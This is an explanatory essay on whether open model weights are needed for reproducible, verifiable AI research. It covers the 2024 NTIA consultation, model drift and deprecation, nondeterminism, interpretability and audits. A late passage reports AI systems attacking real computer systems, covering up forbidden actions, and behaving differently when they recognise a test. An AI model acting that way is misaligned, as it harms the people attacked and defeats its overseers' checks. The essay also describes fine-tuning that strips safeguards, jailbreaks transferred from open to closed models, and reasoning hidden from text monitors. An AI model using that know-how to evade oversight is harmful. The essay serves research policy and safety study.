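# Are Open Weights Necessary for Reproducible, Verifiable Research on AI Models?

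## What is the dispute, and what was the US government told in 2024?

An AI model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Many academics argue that research on AI needs open weights because without them other scientists cannot repeat an experiment or check a company's claims about its product. Opponents answer that a developer can let researchers study a model under supervision without also giving it to criminals and hostile governments. Both sides made their case to the US government in the spring of 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy, asked the public about the risks and benefits of open weights.

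A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it calculates an output from an input such as a typed question. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can run the model. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own machines and offer access through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. A researcher who uses an API usually has black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and receive outputs. White-box access means that the researcher can also read and change the weights and see the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output.

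NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the consultation, describes a spectrum of arrangements between secrecy and full publication. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's website or API. Under structured access, the developer or a third party decides who may do what with a model, and might let vetted researchers, but not the public, work with the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and code, and usually with intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

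People on both sides also tend to confuse reproducibility with verification. A result is reproducible if another team can run the same test on the same model and get the same result, within stated error. A claim about a model is verifiable if an outsider can confirm it without taking the developer's word for it. Suppose two universities send the same thousand exam questions to a model through an API and both record a score of 80%. They have reproduced a result, but they haven't verified the developer's statement that the model never saw those questions in training, and they are still trusting the company to have run the model it named. An auditor allowed into the developer's offices, on the other hand, may verify a claim about the weights even though nobody outside can repeat the audit.

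### The argument against release

A developer who publishes weights cannot take them back or see what people do with them. A hosting site can delete its copy, but anyone who has downloaded the file can still share it. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which distributed its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

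The other half of the argument is about safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data) until it stops refusing. One team did this to a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving the model's performance, according to a study that NTIA cites. Fine-tuning can also add capabilities that a developer left out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the agency that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model of DNA and proteins, somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center concluded that once weights are public, a developer's decision to withhold a dangerous capability is "far from final".

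Safeguards on closed models can also fail. Users get around them with cleverly worded prompts, and fine-tuning, which some developers sell through an API, can weaken them. But a company that runs the model can filter requests, cut off abusive customers and fix weaknesses as they are found. Much of the consultation therefore focused on what commenters called marginal risk, the risk that published weights add to what closed models and older tools such as search engines already make possible.

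### The comments of spring 2024

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to seek views on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The term roughly means general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously endanger security or public health. NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), appeared in February and set a deadline of 27 March. NTIA counted 332 written comments, but the Open Source Initiative's digest, *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, puts the number at 362. The Initiative, a non-profit, had itself joined a letter to the agency drafted by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

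EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains language models and gives them away, argued that releasing weights helps research. In the passages NTIA quotes from its comment, EleutherAI says that open weights let many more people than the staff of a few industrial laboratories look for ways to make models safer, which improves the breadth and depth of the methods they can explore. It adds that the laboratories benefit too, and gives the example of a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues of how language models memorise their training text. Carlini and colleagues wrote in an early version of the paper that their research "would not have been possible" had EleutherAI not published both its GPT-Neo models and the Pile, a large collection of training text.

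This is good evidence, but for a narrower claim than a general need for open weights. To tell whether a model is reciting its training text, a researcher has to know what that text was, so the dataset mattered at least as much as the weights, and a model with public weights and secret data would have been a poor substitute. Part of EleutherAI's wider case, as the Open Source Initiative summarises it, also depends on open data. EleutherAI calls restrictions on open-weight models a costly intervention with comparatively little benefit. It says that open models let the people close to a particular use study a model's internal behaviour and examine the training process, especially the training data, for signs of danger. Those people could study internal behaviour with just the downloaded weights, but they would need a fully open model to examine the data.

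Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, also signed a comment with twenty other people, mostly academics, including Percy Liang of Stanford and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. In the version that Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, put online, the signers call weights "essential for several forms of scientific research", including interpretability (the study of how a model's behaviour arises from what happens inside it), security and safety. They say that broad access "bolsters" reproducibility. They add that some kinds of safety research also need training data and checkpoints, for instance to understand where bias and toxic output come from.

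The signers claim that some fields cannot do without weights, that other work goes better with wide access, and that certain questions remain out of reach even then. They do not claim that all research needs open weights. A survey of how a chatbot answers medical questions, for example, could fall outside all three claims. Their evidence on reproducibility is also thin for such an important claim. They cite an essay by two of the signers, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, on how OpenAI's policies hindered attempts to repeat published work, and one paper in which researchers used a language model to simulate online communities.

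Stanford HAI's signers had done more of the research on risk themselves. They had reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that the studies gave no persuasive evidence that open models add to the danger in any of them except child sexual abuse material. They separately judged the added risk from non-consensual intimate imagery to be considerable. They therefore accepted that releasing weights carries risks, and proposed to deal with many of them at the point where somebody uses a model to do harm.

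Several other groups that NTIA quotes discussed which research depends on weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, said that closed models do not enable research on interpretability, security, cheaper training or robust watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-written text). Hugging Face, which runs a large public model-sharing site, wrote that scientific scrutiny depends on "external reproducibility" and that researchers must share models to validate findings. MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks, saw drawbacks in relying on either open or closed models alone and urged evaluators to use both. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was the most hesitant, saying that nobody had yet established which types of research open weights make possible, and that a laboratory might have the weights but lack the computing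 power or data to do much with them.

The large developers wrote more about security and competition than about scientific research, at least in the passages recorded in the report and the digest. OpenAI described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. It argued that it could do this only because it had kept the weights, because hackers with a downloaded copy could have run the model on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. NTIA also inferred from the case that adversaries may choose closed models even when open ones are available. OpenAI's example shows that a developer loses some ability to detect and stop misuse when it releases weights, but it doesn't establish how much scientists lose when a developer withholds them.

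Google's position was closer to that of the academics. Its filing, as quoted by NTIA, said that openly available models "enable important AI safety research" and mentioned work that had reduced gender bias in BERT, a language model Google had released years earlier. Google also warned that open models could speed up harms such as deepfakes and disinformation. According to a short account by the Open Source Initiative, Microsoft asked for policies that foster innovation and research, and wanted officials to consult open-source developers about the effects of any new rule. The same account says that Meta, the best-known publisher of open weights among the large companies, appealed to the US national interest and to wider access to the benefits of AI. Meta also asked for common, science-based standards for assessing risk.

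A smaller group of commenters proposed giving researchers access without releasing weights. The Transformative Futures Institute, which studies long-term risks from AI, wanted developers to offer models to a wide range of users through APIs while keeping the ability to block dangerous content, prevent misuse and continue safety testing. RAND, the policy research organisation, thought structured access could deliver many of the benefits of release at less risk, but it also said in the same comment that publishing weights helps outsiders find biases and vulnerabilities. Anthony Barrett, who filed as an individual, wrote that "safe and protected independent researcher access" could also secure the benefits of outside evaluation. NTIA put the views of RAND and Barrett in an endnote, where it said that similar research benefits may be possible without making weights widely available.

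The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) told NTIA that its answers would mainly concern powerful autonomous systems, particularly the danger that humans lose control of them. If that is the main concern, the permanence of a release matters more than any single misuse, because no one could withdraw a system that turned out to be uncontrollable once copies were in circulation. NTIA called this risk "as-yet speculative" and largely set it aside because AI agents at the time could not independently carry out complex or open-ended tasks. That was a fair description in mid-2024, but agents have since become far more capable, which weakens NTIA's reason for setting the risk aside.

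### What NTIA concluded

In its July 2024 report, NTIA advised the government not to restrict the release of model weights for the time being, because there was not enough evidence to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that officials continue to collect evidence about the risks of open and closed models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the power to limit access if the dangers came to clearly outweigh the benefits. It also argued that a ban would make it harder for researchers and regulators to learn about the technology and gather the evidence needed for a later decision.

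Most commenters who gave an estimate thought that open models matched closed ones after six months to a year and a half, though EleutherAI thought the gap depended too much on funding to predict. NTIA reasoned that today's closed models therefore give a preview of future open ones. To foresee risks and benefits, it called for audits of certain closed models and said that the government should aim to give independent researchers access to some of them, in addition to the tests that the US AI Safety Institute was planning. NTIA's argument did not include repeating published results, and a programme designed to foresee risks and benefits might do little to help researchers do that.

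NTIA made a stronger claim about testing than the Stanford and Princeton scholars had. It wrote that access to weights is not enough by itself for the more exhaustive kinds of testing, but is "necessary for most useful testing of foundation models". The sentence's only endnote cites NTIA's own March 2024 report on AI accountability, for the observation that independent audits and evaluations are central to any system of accountability. This supports having outside testers, but it provides no evidence of what they would miss without the weights, and no count of useful tests to justify "most".

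NTIA had better support available. IBM had told the agency that evaluations without "deep access", including access to weights, would be severely limited, and the Center for Democracy and Technology had compared black-box with white-box audits over several pages. NTIA cites both, but in a later chapter on research and development, where it makes the milder claim that some research "may require or otherwise benefit from" deeper access than closed models offer. The agency also notes there that the benefit to research may be limited where scientists lack computing power or training data.

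Even on its strongest reading, the sentence about testing concerns only access to the weights. A developer can give an auditor that access on the developer's own machines without releasing the weights publicly. Even if useful testing requires the weights, a further argument is needed to show that everyone must be able to download them. Reproducibility might provide that argument, because it depends on teams that nobody has chosen in advance, including those a developer would rather not admit.

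In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan supported open release more strongly than the report had. It encouraged developers to publish open models and described such models as essential for academic research.

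## Can a result from a closed model be repeated and compared?

About a year before NTIA's consultation, academics were already having a more practical argument about closed models. They disagreed about which models a researcher should have to test before a conference accepts a paper. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) usually show that a new method works by comparing its score with a well-known model's score, called the baseline. For some years the usual baseline was BERT, which anyone could download. Once ChatGPT and GPT-4 became the most talked-about models, researchers could expect reviewers to ask for a comparison with them.

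Anna Rogers proposed in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (2023) that reviewers should not require researchers to compare their work with a model unless it is both open and "reasonably reproducible". Rogers and the nine other NLP researchers who helped with the post argued that outsiders don't know what data a closed model learned from, that the company keeps changing the model, and that hidden software may edit both the question and the answer. Suppose a student's new model scores 85% on a test and GPT-4 scores 80%. The student can't credit the extra five points to the new method, because GPT-4 may already use something similar, may differ in size or training data, or may have seen the test questions. GPT-4's score shows only that some unknown combination of methods and data can reach 80%.

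Testing a closed model can also spoil the test. If the developer keeps the questions researchers send and trains the next version on them, that version may score well because it has already seen them. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training on data sent through its API by default, but Rogers pointed out that one careless colleague could still expose a public benchmark by pasting its questions into the ordinary chat site.

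Rogers asks for more than open weights. The post counts a model as open only if people can download and share it and its developer documents the training data for each version. It counts a model as reasonably reproducible only if the developer releases enough code and data for anyone with the necessary computers to train it again. A model with public weights but secret training data meets neither standard, so the post is in effect an argument for fully open models.

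Rogers also wrote that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied". This claim is stronger than the rule and the rest of the post, where she calls independent analysis of commercial systems necessary. In an addendum, she responds to the objection that researchers can't claim the best result in the field while ignoring the best system. She says they should claim only an improvement over the best open model. That works for a paper about methods, but it would be little help to a hospital deciding which system to buy.

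The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in the field, has adopted part of the idea. The guidance for ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for its conferences, discourages reviewers from asking for comparisons with closed models. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) said they knew of no other research venue with a policy on studying closed language models.

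### When the model changes

The best-known evidence that closed models change came a few months after Rogers's post. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions, including whether particular numbers were prime. In the final version of the paper, half of the 1,000 numbers are prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked the models to think step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, but in June it mostly gave only the answer, and its average response shrank from 638 characters to about four.

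The first version of the paper used 500 primes and no composites. GPT-4's score on that test dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated these figures, and many people concluded that OpenAI had made its product worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post on their blog AI as Normal Technology. If every number on a test is prime, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, though neither can tell a prime from a composite. Both would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composites and found that GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task, and that the models' behaviour had changed but there was no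 evidence that they had lost ability.

The breakdown of answers in the final paper supports much of this. GPT-4 correctly identified 488 of the 500 primes in March and 12 in June, which matches the first version exactly. But it correctly identified 352 of the 500 composites in March and 499 in June, so a test of composites alone would have shown a large improvement.

Those 352 correct answers also suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor judged the March version too harshly, since it can't have answered "prime" every time. Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen hard composites, with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, and GPT-4 probably recognized many of the easy ones as composite.

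The change in behaviour is enough to upset a replication, whether or not the model's ability changed. Two teams that tested "GPT-4" three months apart could have differed by 33 points without either making a mistake. Still, outsiders successfully repeated and corrected this study of a closed model. Narayanan and Kapoor could run the models themselves without the weights, but only because OpenAI was offering both versions as snapshots, dated copies that it said it would not change. They thanked the authors for making the experiments so easy to reproduce. Michaelov and colleagues report that both GPT-3.5 snapshots are no longer available, so outsiders can't rerun that half of the study.

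### When the model disappears

OpenAI withdrew Codex, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to write computer code, even more abruptly. On a Monday in March 2023, it announced that it would end support that Thursday. Narayanan and Kapoor described the consequences in *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, the essay that Stanford HAI's signers later cited to NTIA. They searched computer-science preprints written after August 2021 and found 96 with Codex in the abstract. They considered this an undercount because it excluded papers published elsewhere and papers still in draft. But some of the 96 may only have mentioned Codex, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "hundreds" of papers would become irreproducible, which is more than they had counted.

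After complaints, OpenAI said that researchers could apply to keep using Codex, but the company would decide whom to approve, and access would last only "for a limited period of time" that it did not specify. It advised everyone else to move to GPT-3.5. Switching models didn't help anyone checking an old paper, because if a result fails on a different model, nobody can tell whether the paper was wrong or the models differ. Codex may be an extreme case, because it had been in a free trial phase for over a year, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*. But at the time OpenAI kept its snapshots of newer models for only three months.

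### Measuring the product or the model

Michaelov and colleagues call drift and deprecation together the versioning problem. Results from an experiment are informative about future runs only if the same model is still available. They also describe a credit assignment problem, which would remain even if a closed model never changed. A chatbot is a whole system, which may include instructions the company adds to the user's question, filters, web search and more than one language model. If OpenAI had connected GPT-4 to a calculator between March and June 2023, its score on primes might have risen without any change to the model itself, and an outsider would have had no reliable way to find out why. An API usually gives researchers more control, but developers still hide some of the system, such as parts of the procedure for choosing words from the model's probabilities.

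This is a serious problem for somebody who wants to know which training method works best, and a smaller one for somebody who wants to know which product works best. Michaelov and colleagues accept that, with stable versions, researchers could test and compare closed systems as complete products, provided they made no claims about why one did better. The paper sets out what closed and open-weight models can support for six research goals:

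| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | In principle, if researchers can get round the versioning problem | Yes |
| Compare models | In principle, if they can also get round the credit assignment problem | Yes |
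| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | In principle, if the developer also provides enough information | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internals | No | Sometimes, but it may also take training data or code |

The middle column is somewhat too harsh for API users. Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as something like ChatGPT in a browser, and argue that the extra information developers supply rarely solves the problem. But for a simple measurement, a dated snapshot solves much of it as long as the developer keeps it running. The difference between "in principle" and "yes" in the third row therefore depends largely on support policies, which a company could change without publishing any weights.

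The "yes" for comparing open-weight models is too generous by Rogers's standard. If two developers publish weights but keep their training data secret, either model may have seen the test questions. Later in the paper, Michaelov and colleagues warn that unknown overlap between training and test data can distort results, and they recommend fully open models where possible.

The first two goals need little or no repetition. A single good performance shows that a system can do a task, and a mathematician can check a proof written by a closed model without access to the model. But people can easily read too much into such successes. Rogers gives the example of ChatGPT, which surprised people who thought of it as a language model by playing chess, though badly. If its training text contained a lot of chess, this ability may reflect that data more than any general property of language models.

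A closed model may also be the right one to study. Hundreds of millions of people use commercial chatbots, and a psychologist who wants to know how those chatbots affect their users should test them with their hidden instructions and filters in place, rather than test an open model in a laboratory. Rogers likewise recommends studying whether people trust chatbots' answers and check them. The results of such studies will become outdated as the products change, and they may not apply to AI models in general. The European Open Source AI Index raises the second concern about researchers who look only at GPT-5.2.

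### Repeating a test with the weights in hand

A researcher who has downloaded a model can keep the exact version used in a paper and, if the licence allows, share it. This solves the problems of drift and deprecation, but many studies are hard to repeat for reasons that have little to do with the model. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 that applied language models to software engineering, 394 from an earlier literature review and 246 from three leading conferences. They checked each paper and its accompanying files by hand for seven kinds of warning sign, or "reproducibility smells": problems with code, data, documentation, software environment, version records, the model itself, and access or legal terms.

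Siddiq and colleagues found persistent gaps in shared code and other files, in descriptions of the software environment and in version records, despite modest improvements in recent years. Some conferences award badges to papers whose authors supply their materials, but the badges did not reliably mean that the code would run or that the study would stay reproducible. To assess code, they looked for a working link, the necessary scripts and instructions for running them. This kind of inspection can show that a study can't be repeated, but not that a repeat would succeed. Even so, most of the seven categories mainly concern what researchers write down and share, and publishing a model's weights would not supply a missing script.

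Even with complete records, the same model can give different answers to the same question. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program running it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Outputs often differ even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token and identical inputs should produce identical outputs.

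The AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

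In passages that Willison (2025) quotes, Thinking Machines argued that a model's answers to the same prompt vary mainly because the load on the server varies. Companies process requests from several users in a batch, and the software may order its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The answer a researcher gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common theory had instead attributed the variation to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

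The company fixed this by rewriting the low-level routines so that batch size no longer affected the calculation. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a summary by Morph, which sells code-editing models, 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before the change, and all 1,000 outputs matched afterwards.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, shows that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can alter a model's answers, just as changing the batch size can. The effect is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, because a small rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the chain and the final score.

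Someone who runs an open-weight model can fix these conditions, or at least report them. They can also make its output exactly repeatable if they accept a slower speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. The mode slows SGLang by 34.35% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' own version. An API user depends on the developer to accept that slowdown, and Michaelov and colleagues found that even APIs that let users adjust how the program picks tokens did not offer fully deterministic output.

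For many studies, this variation between runs matters less than drift. A team can run a test several times and report the average and the spread, and another team can then reproduce the result within the stated error even if no two transcripts match. Rounding is also very unlikely to explain a 33-point fall between two versions of GPT-4.

### What developers can do, and what they offer

Developers could make closed models much more useful for research by keeping dated snapshots available for longer. They already give more warning than OpenAI gave Codex users. In its public schedule, *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date on the snapshot, and will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down six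 snapshots on 11 December 2026, including its original GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3, according to the trade site Private DevOps. Google permanently deactivates retired models, making them inaccessible, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

These periods give a business enough time to move its software to a new model, but they are short for scientific research. If a team had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the summer of 2026 and published in December, its readers could no longer have repeated the work through Anthropic's own API, though some cloud companies that resell the models set their own retirement dates. A provider can also remove a model's settings. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 to reduce randomness, but Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and its newer models already rejected any value except the default.

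In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would keep the weights of every model it releases publicly. One of its reasons was the value of research on past models. It said it still had to retire models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

Under the promise, Anthropic could bring an old model back but doesn't have to, and researchers can't query a model that is only in storage. The deprecation schedule acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for "ongoing and comparative studies". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised the commitment in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* but said that much work remained to find practical ways of keeping past models in use.

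So far Anthropic has made an exception for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it on the chat site for paying subscribers and on the API for people who ask (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). The API is more useful for repeating an experiment, because on the chat site researchers again have to separate the model from the product. Anthropic says it intends to grant requests liberally, but it hasn't committed to doing the same for every future model.

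Michaelov and colleagues ask for more dependable access, in which researchers can choose an exact version, use it for long enough to make most comparisons, and have some assurance that the developer is keeping its word. A company could provide all of this without releasing weights. It could still refuse a particular researcher or end the service, whereas a researcher who has stored a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it after the developer stops supporting it.

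## Which research needs the weights, and which needs more?

A study that measures only a model's output doesn't need the weights, as long as the developer keeps the same version running. Other studies need the probability the model gave to each possible answer or the calculations behind those probabilities, and some need its training text. A developer can grant several of these kinds of access without publishing the weights.

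### Seeing the probabilities

A chatbot shows its user the tokens it picks but not the probabilities behind the choice. In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, a model completes a sentence about a camper who forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" is unlikely but physically possible, while "water" is impossible. A model that assigns "leaves" a higher probability than "water" has learned something about the physical world. But if a chatbot completes the sentence with "clothes", the researcher can't tell how it ranks the other two words.

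The researcher could ask the chatbot which ending makes more sense, but that is a different test. Michaelov and colleagues discuss the same problem with grammar, where asking a model to judge two sentences partly measures how well it answers questions. Earlier work suggests that this favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. In medicine, a chatbot can give a numerical confidence for a diagnosis, but that number may not match the probability it calculated.

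A developer could solve this by returning the probabilities through its API. Some APIs do so for the words the model produced. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn or several generations old, that gives probabilities for words the researcher chooses. Researchers need open weights for this kind of study mainly because developers have stopped offering those probabilities through their APIs.

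### Changing the calculation

Probabilities don't reveal how the model arrived at them. To find out, interpretability researchers often use activation patching, in which they change one part of the calculation and watch what happens to the answer. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of". The experiment has four steps:

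1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, at a chosen layer and word, with the one saved from the clean run. Let the model finish the calculation from there.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved back towards Paris.

One possible measure is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". The share of the original behaviour that the patch restores is then:

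(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

With invented figures of 4 for the clean run, −2 for the corrupted run and 2.5 for the patched run, the share is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75. That single activation carried enough information about the landmark to restore three quarters of the difference between the two prompts. A researcher can repeat the experiment at every layer and word to map where the information travels. The shares don't have to add up to one, because two activations may carry the same information. The map may also look different for another pair of prompts.

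Ordinary APIs don't allow the third step, but a downloaded copy of the weights does. A service that ran the model elsewhere and carried out the researcher's instructions could also allow it.

### What researchers have done with weights

In 2024, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told NTIA that nobody had established which research open weights make possible. Its staff later investigated this in *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025). They reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open-weight models in the title or abstract. In 258 of them, the researchers used a model in a way that required its weights.

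| What the researchers did | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned a model for a particular task or subject | 67% |
| Examined its weights, activations or structure | 27% |
| Compressed it to run on less memory or computing power | 27% |
| Modified it in some other way | 16% |
| Continued its general training on large amounts of new text | about 8% |
| Combined models, or parts of them | about 8% |
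| Tested how it ran on different hardware | 1% |

Many papers appear in more than one row. For comparison, Miller and colleagues collected 137 papers that used closed models. All 129 that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted the models without fine-tuning them. The team had to search separately for the other eight, which fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API.

The percentages in the table don't show how much AI research needs weights, because Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers that only prompted an open model. Dividing 258 by 550 doesn't give that figure either, since many of the rejected papers mentioned a model without using it. The finding about closed models is firmer, because the team didn't filter those papers by type of use and still found almost nothing but prompting.

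Some of the work in the table needed weights only because of what OpenAI's fine-tuning API offered at the time. Miller and colleagues compared against that API, and it changed during their study. OpenAI added a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, which many of the papers had used open models to do. It also halved the upload limit for data, from 1GB to 512MB. No API would be enough for other work, such as testing whether a model runs well on a phone, because the weights have to be on the phone.

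### Do auditors need to see inside the model?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outsiders who check a model for dangers need to see more than its answers. Their first reason is that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so querying a model can reveal failures but can't show that there are none.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the minimum auditors should get, because they are easy to repeat, work on any system, and give results that are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues could accept most of this, since a minimum may not be enough. But the guarantee fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's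 interpretability team, researchers at Anthropic have tried to counter this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by steering the model. Steering means altering a model's activations as it runs, so an auditor who can only send prompts cannot do it.

Casper and colleagues then argue that access to a model's internals gives auditors better tools. One is the gradient, which measures how a small change in the input would affect the output. A program can use it to search for inputs that make the model fail. This works very well on image models because a program can change a pixel slightly, but it can't do the same with a word. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. They also report that researchers developed several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, then tried them on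 the closed ones. Those researchers needed some model's weights, but not the weights of the model they were attacking.

Fine-tuning is a stronger argument for needing the weights. Because fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, an auditor who can't fine-tune it can't easily tell whether the developer removed dangerous knowledge or only taught the model to refuse. But a limited API may be enough for this. In one study that Miller and colleagues describe, researchers weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on a few examples through OpenAI's service.

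Interpretability is the least proven of the tools. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Prompting the model can only produce examples, but an auditor with access to the activations could train a classifier on them to detect whether a user had sounded liberal or conservative. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander. But a capable model has to process what a user wrote to reply sensibly, so the classifier will usually succeed, even on a model that treats all users alike. A failure might also mean only that the classifier was poor.

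Casper and colleagues also hoped that thoroughly understanding a model's mechanisms would support strong assurances about its behaviour, though they called scaling up this work an open challenge. That hope has since faded. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic made a similar change and now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

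But Lindsey also gives a newer reason for looking inside models. Many safety checks rely on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. As models do more reasoning without writing it down, tests that rely on text will catch less of it.

Finally, Casper and colleagues argue that some faults come from the training data or development decisions, which auditors can't see in either the model's answers or its weights. They therefore want auditors to have documents, code and data as well. They think developers can provide all this securely while keeping the weights on their own servers, so their argument supports deeper access for auditors, not public release.

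### Who can study the strongest models

Interpretability researchers outside the large companies depend on models they can download and on tools that the companies decide to share. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which follows the steps of a model's computation as it responds to a single prompt, and a study of the mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its closed models. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire then tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood. Outsiders could therefore try the method, but they couldn't check Anthropic's findings about Haiku.

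Some of those findings were tentative. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that many of the connections they calculated between concepts in Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. They suggested that these were interference, a by-product of packing many concepts into a limited space. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, acknowledge that the company had made this suggestion "without further evidence". To study the question, they trained a very small, single-layer model. A university could do the same experiment, which suggests that some basic questions about how these networks work don't require a commercial model. But only Anthropic can check whether the answer holds in Haiku.

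The tools companies share are usually most useful on another developer's model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. They released the code and an online demonstration that runs on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google DeepMind, by contrast, publishes the weights of its Gemma models and has released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for reading their activations.

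Outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage when a closed model does something alarming. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and that Anthropic's team has worked hard to find out why. These investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted. Other scientists can read Anthropic's conclusions but can't repeat the analysis, and Anthropic has a stake in the results because the model is its own product.

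### Do findings carry over to closed models?

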